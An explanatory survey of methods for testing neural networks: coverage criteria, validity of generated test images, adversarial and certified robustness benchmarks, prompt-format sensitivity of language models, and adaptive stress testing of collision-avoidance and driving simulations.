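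Both sets raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In Llama-type models, which generate text one word at a time, the harmless alterations added 21.8 percentage points of strong neuron activation coverage and the harmful ones added 22.6. Averaged over all configurations, the harmful alterations added 0.32 points more than the harmless ones according to the abstract, or 0.28 according to the detailed results. The difference was statistically significant for most criteria outside the NLC family, so errors do affect neuron activations, but the effect is far too small to be useful. Averaging over words may partly explain this, since one misspelled word in a sentence of twenty contributes only a twentieth of each neuron's average.

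The criteria did much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared a varied test set with a set of near-copies of a few inputs and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the varied set to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This held in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. A similar test of balance between classes compared a set of inputs from one class, a set with twice as many inputs from that class, and a set of that larger size drawn from two classes. The scores followed the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations. Part of that order is nearly automatic, since doubling a test set can hardly lower most of these criteria. The comparison between the two larger sets is more informative because they are the same size.

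These results seem to contradict the image experiments, in which the older criteria scored noisy copies higher than real images, because the studies measured different things. Yuan and colleagues counted only coverage beyond what the training data had achieved. Real test images resemble training images and so add little, while random noise produces new neuron values. Ren and colleagues counted all the coverage that a test set achieved, which is probably the better choice for a tester who wants to measure variety.

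The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 inputs, the researchers replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until they had 10,000 new inputs. They altered the starting inputs at random in the unguided search, while in the guided search they put altered inputs that raised coverage back into the queue for further changes.

| Guide | Errors in 10,000 inputs | Time |
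|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, while its abstract gives 4.56%. The counts support the second figure, which is the rise in percentage points from 15.89% to 20.45%. In relative terms, the guided search found 29% more errors. Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors, a gain well within what chance would produce.

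Even the 29% may overstate the benefit of coverage. The guided search could alter the same input repeatedly, so some inputs went through several rounds of changes, and an input that has changed more is more likely to get a different answer. It may also have changed so much that a different answer is correct, or that it no longer belongs to the task. A fairer comparison would let the unguided search make repeated changes too and give it the same computing time. On translation and summarisation, the search with all three criteria took 7,702 seconds (over two hours), and a random search could try many inputs in that time.

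Ren and colleagues suggest a more modest use of coverage, in which a team that can label only a few thousand examples could use it to pick a varied selection. This seems the safest application, since variety is what the criteria measure best. It still requires access to the model's internal outputs, which companies that sell access to a model through an API generally don't provide. Other criteria, such as input distribution coverage, don't need this access because they measure the variety of the inputs themselves.

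## Generated test images and whether they are valid

A search that repeatedly alters an image to raise coverage or cause an error may produce an image that no longer depicts anything. In 2021, Dola and colleagues ran three test generators on eight networks that recognize handwritten digits or house numbers. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, meaning they fell outside the distribution of the training images as estimated by a statistical model.

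The share of invalid images varied with the tool and the type of edit. DeepConcolic, which combines logical reasoning about a network with trial runs, produced only invalid images. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, produced 36% to 46% invalid images for three of the digit networks and under 1% for the fourth. With DeepXplore, covering part of a digit with a small patch made more than 90% of the images invalid. Adding small black rectangles made under 1% of them invalid, probably because these digits already have a black background.

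### How an autoencoder scores an image

The statistical model was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the vector instead of a single value. In the version Dola and colleagues used, the decoder does the same for each pixel.

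To score an image, the program encodes it, draws a latent vector from the resulting distribution, decodes the vector, and calculates how probable the original pixels are. If pixel i has the value xᵢ, and the decoder gives it a mean of μᵢ and a spread of σᵢ, the score on a log scale is

ln p(x) = −Σᵢ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + ln σᵢ] + constant.

The VAE has only learned to rebuild images like those in the training data, so unfamiliar images usually get lower scores. If the decoder predicts 0 for a background pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise has raised the pixel to 0.1, the score falls by 0.1²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.5. A person would hardly notice the change, but a digit with 600 such pixels loses 300 points.

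The researchers also needed a cut-off score. As examples of invalid input for the digit networks, they took pictures of clothing in the same size and format. They tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of rejected images that really were clothing and R is the share of clothing images that the cut-off rejected. The best cut-off had an F-measure of 0.99. It wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing. For house numbers, with animals and vehicles as the invalid examples, the error rates were 2.4% and 6.2%.

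Dola and colleagues then added the score to DeepXplore's objective. If g(x) is the original objective, the new search maximises

g(x) + λ·p(x),

where λ sets how much validity counts. The search otherwise works as in DeepXplore, but it keeps only images that expose an error and score above the cut-off. The new search found 5.6 times as many valid digits as DeepXplore with a filter added afterwards, and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time per valid image fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE guided the search and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the images valid too.

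### Coverage from invalid images

Invalid images can make a test set look more thorough than it is by raising its neuron coverage. One of the digit networks had 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of them, a coverage of 0.692. Adding the first 100 invalid images activated six more and raised coverage to 0.808.

Across the eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria, the invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones 72% of the time.

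### Images outside the task and images with the wrong label

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

A valid image can still be a bad test if its expected label is wrong. Most generators start from an image with a known label and use the same label for the edited version. If the edits turn a 5 into a clear 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, the tool records a failure even though that classification is correct.

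To measure both problems, Riccio and Tonella collected images that five generators had reported as failures. They asked 220 people what the images showed, two per image, and discarded images if the two disagreed about validity. They also ran the VAE validator from the 2021 study. The table shows some results. SINVAD is a generator that alters latent vectors, and DeepJanus redraws digits as editable outlines.

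| Generator and images | Valid according to the VAE | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| SINVAD, handwritten digits | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| SINVAD, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| SINVAD, ImageNet pizzas | 100% | 60% | 83% |

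SINVAD's generated images of house numbers looked realistic, but most of them no longer showed a 5. People confirmed only about six of its 100 reported failures as real mistakes by the network. A validator like the VAE cannot detect the changed digit, because a 1 is as typical a house number as a 5.

Nearly all of the digits DLFuzz generated revealed real mistakes by the model, but its edits are so slight that it tests little beyond the starting images. Riccio and Tonella consider such noise more relevant to security, where an attacker might add it deliberately, than to ordinary use.

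### Searching in a latent space

Most random changes to pixels only add noise, whereas a small change to a latent vector can alter the slant of a digit or the colour of a car. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a search that works with any generator that has a latent space:

1. Start from a latent vector z whose image the classifier labels correctly.
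2. Make 25 variants by adding random noise ε, multiplied by a step size δ, so that z′ = z + δ·ε.
3. Turn each variant into an image, run the classifier on it, and calculate its fitness.
4. Stop if any fitness is negative. Otherwise, keep the ten variants with the lowest fitness.
5. Build 15 new variants by joining the first part of one kept vector to the last part of another and adding noise. Limit each number to the range seen in training.
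6. If the best fitness has not changed, double δ. Otherwise, reset it. Repeat from step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

The fitness of an image is

fitness(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class.

For example, a classifier might give a picture of a 9 a confidence of 0.80 for "9" and 0.15 for "4", its closest rival. The fitness is the difference, 0.65. One variant gets 0.60 and 0.12, for a fitness of 0.48, and another gets 0.52 and 0.41, for a fitness of 0.11. The search favours the second variant because its fitness is lower. Some rounds later, a descendant gets 0.44 for "9" and 0.47 for "4". Its fitness is −0.03, so the classifier labels the image "4" and the search stops.

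This search requires only the classifier's confidence scores. But the fitness also falls if the picture is actually turning into a 4, so the search can succeed by changing the true label.

### Three kinds of generator on five tasks

Maryam and colleagues ran the search with a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. A GAN trains one network to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in stages, here guided by a text prompt. The tasks covered handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

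Each generator made 100 starting images per task. The table covers the searches that used the larger of two initial step sizes. It counts those ending in a misclassified image that people found valid and still gave its original label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
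| Pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The GAN did best on digits and house numbers, and the diffusion model did best on the other three tasks. The paper says the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, which is 32 more images, or about seven times as many.

The VAE did badly on photographs partly because its starting images were poor. The classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bear images. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with SINVAD, whose VAE they could not adapt to ImageNet.

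The diffusion model had an advantage because it was a version of Stable Diffusion, already trained on other images before the researchers adapted it to each task. It was also slow, taking one to two seconds per image, while the other generators took at most 21 milliseconds. A full search of 250 rounds with 25 images each would take more than three hours for a single teddy bear, but with the larger step the average search on that task ended after about seven rounds.

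Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the generators that larger steps make images less valid or less likely to keep their labels, but there were exceptions. When the diffusion model used the larger step instead of the smaller one on house numbers, the number of misclassified images rose from 66 to 95, while the number that people confirmed as real mistakes fell from 15 to 4.

The "364 human evaluations" in the paper's abstract refers to the number of participants. Two people completed each of the 182 surveys. Together, the participants judged about 1,800 images and made about 3,600 individual judgements. An image counted as valid only if both people who saw it agreed.

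Differential testing needs no labels. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches a GAN's latent space for images on which two classifiers disagree, favouring images that differ from one another. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found on average four times as many disagreements as an existing tool with the same testing budget. The images still have to be valid, because a tester learns little about either classifier from a disagreement over an unrecognisable image.

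### Counting combinations of features

A latent space can also show which kinds of image a test set lacks. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) first filters out images that appear to lie outside the training distribution. It encodes the rest with a VAE and ignores any latent dimension that hardly varies between images. It divides each remaining dimension into intervals that should contain equal shares of the images. Coverage is the share of intervals, or of combinations of intervals, that the tests reach.

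Their example uses simple white shapes on a black background. The VAE has five useful dimensions, which roughly correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Each dimension is divided into four intervals, so there are 20 to cover. The filter removes one of the four test images, which is completely black. The other three cover 11 intervals, or 55%. Because the decoder turns latent vectors back into images, the researchers could generate two new images that covered the nine missing intervals.

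Single intervals are easy to cover, so the main experiments count combinations of three. With k dimensions and m intervals in each, the number of such combinations is

C(k, 3) × m³,

where C(k, 3) is the number of ways to choose three dimensions. Five dimensions with ten intervals each give 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 combinations. The method leaves out any combination too improbable to expect in the data.

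This coverage measure depends more on the variety of tests than on their number. In 585 of 750 comparisons on the white shapes, adding images with new features raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images with familiar features.

The evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more faults is weaker than it looks. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. They built their test sets by starting with the images in the first interval of one dimension and adding one interval at a time, up to the twentieth. Each test set contained all the earlier ones, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images could fall. The number of images in each set would have shown a similar correlation with misclassifications. The experiment doesn't show that the more varied of two equally large test sets finds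 more failures.

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) examined input distribution coverage and three other measures on seven networks and six image collections. Coverage was strongly related to the share of faults a test set detected, but the shape of the relationship varied widely between networks and was usually far from a straight line. A coverage score of 60% could therefore mean good testing for one network and poor testing for another.

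To address this, they use each network's training data to work out how coverage relates to fault detection for that network. A tester can then predict how many of the faults a new test set will detect before anyone labels it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error of these predictions was 0.18 with input distribution coverage and 0.09 with mutation scores.

### Unusual images that are real

The main objection to automatic validity checks is that they learn what is normal from the training data, while testers are looking for situations missing from that data. A filter trained only on daytime photographs may reject a night-time photograph that the classifier mislabels.

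Riccio and Tonella found that a VAE can reject test images that people can read. DeepJanus generated house numbers in black and white, while the training data were colour photographs. The VAE rejected all of them, but of the images on which people agreed, they could read 61%. The VAE also rejected most of DLFuzz's digits because their backgrounds were not completely black.

The VAE was wrong about 83 of the 93 DeepXplore digits whose validity two people agreed on. It rejected 65, all of which the people had recognised, and accepted 28, of which they had called 18 invalid. DeepXplore had made some images almost entirely black or white, and an almost black image probably scores well because most of a normal digit image is black.

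These results also cast doubt on the 42% figure and the coverage example, which both relied on the same kind of VAE. Some of the "invalid" images that raised coverage to 0.808 may have been odd but readable digits. The cut-off was designed to separate digits from clothing, which is much easier than separating readable digits from unreadable ones.

Whether an image counts as valid also depends on the generative model used to check it. When Dola and colleagues repeated their 2021 analysis with PixelCNN++ instead of a VAE, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, more than half of which the VAE had accepted. On ImageNet, the usual error was accepting invalid images rather than rejecting valid ones. Both automatic validators in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted every image, including some from SINVAD that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts.

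In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) generate images from parts of a generator's latent space that correspond to rare inputs. They report that this targets rare failures better than existing methods. But the generator is unlikely to produce a kind of image that was missing from its training data.

A validity filter is easier to justify if the finished system also uses it. Dola and colleagues suggested this in 2021, with a validator that returns an error for unfamiliar images instead of passing them to the classifier. Testers could then leave rejected images out of the classifier's tests, but they would need to check separately how often the filter rejects images that people can read. If testers use the filter but the finished system does not, the classifier will still have to label unusual images, so people should look at the rejected images that the classifier got wrong before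 discarding them.

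## Measuring robustness to changed inputs

To test robustness, a tester starts with a photograph that has a known label, changes it in ways that should not affect the label, and checks the classifier's answer. The result depends on which changes the tester allows, and on whether the tester averages over them or looks for the worst one. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Changes allowed | What the number means |
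|---|---|---|
| Corruption error | A fixed list, such as fog and blur | Average error over the list |
| Adversarial accuracy | Any change up to a set size | Share of images still classified correctly after the strongest attack found |
| Certified accuracy | Any change up to a set size | Share of images with a guarantee that no such change produces an error |
| Local failure probability | Random changes to one image | Chance that a random change produces an error |

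### Average error over a list of corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the corrupted images on which ResNet-50's scores varied so much with the random seed. It applies 15 corruptions to the ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others for every network, so the measure divides a network's error by that of AlexNet, the early network. For corruption c,

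CE_c = (E_c,1 + … + E_c,5) / (A_c,1 + … + A_c,5),

where E_c,s is the network's error rate at severity s and A_c,s is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. If a network misclassifies 40% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 50%.

Mean corruption error is easy to misread because it is relative to AlexNet's error. For example, a copy of the ImageNet-C leaderboard on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists a ResNet-50 with a mean corruption error of 53.6% and an ordinary error of 24.2%. The 53.6% is not the share of corrupted images that the network misclassifies, and the difference between the two figures has no meaning.

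The average can also hide a serious weakness to one kind of corruption, so a developer who expects fog needs the separate score for fog. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *RobustBench* documentation gives an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the heaviest fog. An ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three classifiers trained to resist attacks were right on only 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. According to the same page, such training does help on average across all the corruptions.

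### Bounds on worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier f labels correctly after every allowed change:

A(ε) = share of images x, with label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the largest size allowed. Testers often measure size by the largest change to any single colour value, and set ε to 8/255. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can then move up or down by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Nobody can try every combination, so testers search for one that makes the model give a wrong answer.

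The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every value a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, pulls back any value that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats. If PGD finds a change that causes an error, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, the image may still not be robust because a better attack might find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on A(ε).

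A proof works the other way. If a tool proves that no allowed change causes an error, the image is certainly robust, but if the tool finds no proof, the image may still be robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ A(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a case where the upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack nearly meet. The developers of a handwritten-digit classifier had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The gap is only 64 of the 10,000 test images, for which no attack succeeded but the proof does not rule one out.

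### Weak attacks and inflated scores

A robustness score based only on an attack can be far too high. Suppose that a classifier's raw scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, which it converts into probabilities, giving the first class 87%. If a developer multiplies all the raw scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but the probability of the first class now rounds to exactly 100%. The gradient that PGD relies on becomes zero, so PGD fails. The classifier then appears robust, even though the same changed inputs still fool it.

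Croce and Hein replaced the usual objective with one that ignores scale:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For 5, 3 and 1 the result is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is the same for 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD with the usual objective, and 41.16% with a version of the new one.

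AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier. Two are versions of PGD with different objectives, and both shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the classifier's scores, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every classifier, so a developer cannot weaken the test by tuning the attacks badly.

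Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involved no randomness. All but one had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Another fell from 31.4% to zero, although PGD with the usual objective would have left it at 89.5%. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times.

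Most of the original developers had tested their models with a few fixed attacks, which missed many errors. AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, and Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that anyone has found under attack. It runs AutoAttack on each one and accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. Even extra runs of AutoAttack's own attacks can find many more errors. One CIFAR-10 model, which its developers had reported at 52.4%, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 7.4% after further runs of two of the same attacks, including 30 restarts of Square Attack.

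Adaptive attacks have changed which model ranks first. A model that uses a technique called MeanSparse has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that works around its blocked gradients reduces this to 73.10%, below another model's 73.71%. An ordinarily trained network in the same ranking is 94.78% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under attack.

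The table shows the leading models. CIFAR-100 has small images like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Images | Largest change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024. The 62.12% is probably too high, because it is a MeanSparse model's score under AutoAttack, and adaptive attacks lowered such models' scores by two to three points on the other two image sets.

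Bunzel also found that the 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture. Developers who don't expect attackers may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about which attacks to allow. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the altered images. This objection is weaker if attackers know about the detector, since they can then try to fool it too. *Auto-ART* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that testing with only one measure of the size of a change misses failures that appear under others.

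### The chance of failure near one image

An image counts as a failure under attack whether one allowed change in ten causes an error or one in a trillion. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure the difference. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, the local failure probability is

Pr( f(X′) ≠ f(x) ),

where X′ is a randomly altered copy of x. The tester has to choose the distribution of the alterations, for example to match the noise of a particular camera. This measure suits accidental changes. If an attacker chooses the change, the worst case matters more.

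Estimating a small probability by plain sampling takes many samples. If one altered copy in a million causes an error, a tester needs about 100 million copies to see 100 errors. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which approaches the errors in stages. In a simple version, the tester draws 1,000 altered copies and keeps the 100 that come closest to an error. The tester then duplicates these and varies them at random, rejecting any variation that is further from an error than the furthest of the 100, until there are 1,000 again. Each stage reaches a region about a tenth as likely as the one before. If the copies reach the errors after six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester has used thousands of copies rather than millions. If the search finds no errors, this is only statistical evidence that there are none.

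Training against attacks also tends to reduce this probability. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models. Training against attacks usually improved both worst-case accuracy and accuracy under random changes more than methods designed for random changes did, although those methods kept more of the accuracy on unaltered images.

### Randomised smoothing

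Testers can turn a probability of this kind into a worst-case guarantee with randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

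Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. If p is above one half, the winning class stays the same for every altered image within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The formula follows from the worst possible arrangement of the other answers, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary. If p is 0.99, this boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image a distance r towards it lowers the winning class's probability to

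Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Under any other arrangement, the same move lowers the probability by no more than this.

The radius R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by about 5 of its 255 steps. It does not cover every attack at 8/255, since changing every value by 8 steps gives a distance of 1.74. On a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than one step per value. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the finished system has to run the network many times for each image. The winning class can also be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images where that class is correct and R is at least the required distance.

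Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester must estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share. If all 100 noisy copies got the same answer, the observed share would be 1 and the formula would give an infinite radius. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the 95% lower bound is about 0.983, which gives a radius of 1.06 instead of the 1.16 from the observed share. If all 1,000 agree, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.997 and a radius of about 1.37. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is only about 2.0. A 95% bound can be wrong up to one time in 20, so Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%.

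### Proofs about the network itself

Verification tools are designed to prove that a property of the original network holds for every allowed change to the input. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain that even simple properties can be extremely hard to verify, because the computation required can grow very quickly with network size.

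One approach calculates the range of values that each neuron can produce. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each output x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges calculates limits of −0.2 and 0.2, so it cannot prove that the result stays below 0.15. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and checking each half separately shrinks the limits to −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough for the proof. But the number of pieces can double with every split. Better tools also track how each neuron depends on the input, which gives tighter limits with fewer splits.

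In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a contest between such tools in July 2025. It had 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines these two techniques, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time, but lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers usually did not know the right answer, so when tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input demonstrating it. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

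Networks that are easy to verify can be much less accurate. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. The two bounds almost meet, but the model is only 44.73% accurate on unaltered images.

### Prompt formats

The difference between average and worst case also matters for language models, because a tester can format the same question in many ways. One prompt might use "Question:" and another "QUESTION -", with the answer on the same line or the next. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured how much such details affected accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples. For Llama 2 13B, a small open model of the time, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points, but the median gap across tasks and models was about 7.5 points with ten formats per task.

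The lowest score among the tested formats is an upper bound on the score for the worst possible format, just as an attack gives an upper bound for images. The gap between the best and worst formats can come partly from chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% with every format, and each format is tested on its own 1,000 random questions, the highest of ten scores will be about four points above the lowest on average. Using the same questions for every format reduces this noise.

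Individual answers can be unstable even when the gap is small. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model answers only the first correctly in one format and only the second in the other. The model scores 50% in each format, so the gap is zero, but it gets neither question right in both formats. To detect this instability, the tester has to compare the answers question by question, as invariance tests do.

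Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the oracle. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring rules that rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates. Some of this reduction could be due to grading mistakes, which also shrink real differences in accuracy. Better grading would not remove every failure. When extra spaces made GPT-4o change its answer from "unknown" to "cirque", the new answer was wrong.

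### Changes nobody specified

All of these measures require someone to specify the changes in advance, as a list, a maximum size or a distribution. A developer can lower the corruption error by training on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the new score won't measure how well the network handles other corruptions. Even a listed corruption can differ from its real counterpart. A program may blur a whole picture evenly, while a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones.

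Limits on the size of a change also leave out many harmless changes. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every colour value by the full 255 steps. A person would hardly notice, but the change is far outside the 8/255 limit, so a proof for that limit does not cover it. The tester could add sideways shifts, rotations, reflections and dirt on the lens to the specification, but this covers only the kinds of change that somebody has thought of.

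## Searching for rare crashes in driving simulation

A tester who cannot list every harmful change in advance can put the system into use and count its failures. For driverless cars this takes an impractical number of miles, as Kalra and Paddock showed in *Driving to safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

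| What the fleet has to show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After 5 billion miles, a fleet that was 20% safer would have a 50% chance of proving it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on injuries. Strictly, though, testing would have to start again after a major software update.

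### Rewarding likely failures

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but in an ordinary simulation nearly all of them are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing steers the simulation towards failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, so it also suits learned systems.

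In an ordinary simulation, chance decides what the pilots do each second. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses these disturbances and receives a reward:

- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d, the smallest distance between the aircraft. This tells the search whether it is getting closer.
- At every step before the end, it receives ln p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

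The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among sequences that end in failure, the search ranks the most likely highest. Suppose one collision requires three manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.00001. The first sequence scores 3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −6.9 and the second scores −11.5, so the first ranks higher. Without this term, the search could return crashes that no system could prevent, because a simulated car can always cause one by swerving into the oncoming lane at the last moment.

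The search was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising sequences more often while still exploring new ones. The Federal Aviation Administration had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to any moment by replaying them.

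The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data. In 18 of them, it found a near-collision, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, issued an instruction to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the simulated pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received an instruction to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

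*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to simulated cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network found more probable failures than the tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

### A find rate is not a failure rate

The search succeeded in 18% of encounters, but this figure does not measure how often ACAS X ordinarily fails. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran almost 6 million ordinary simulations from the radar-based model with a later version of ACAS X, and about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near-collision, roughly a thousandth of the search's rate. The ordinary failure rate also depends on which encounters are simulated. On another set of 100,000, the same version had a near-collision rate of 1.9%, more than a hundred times the rate in the first set.

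Nor is it certain that the other 82 encounters were safe, since the search may have missed a near-collision.

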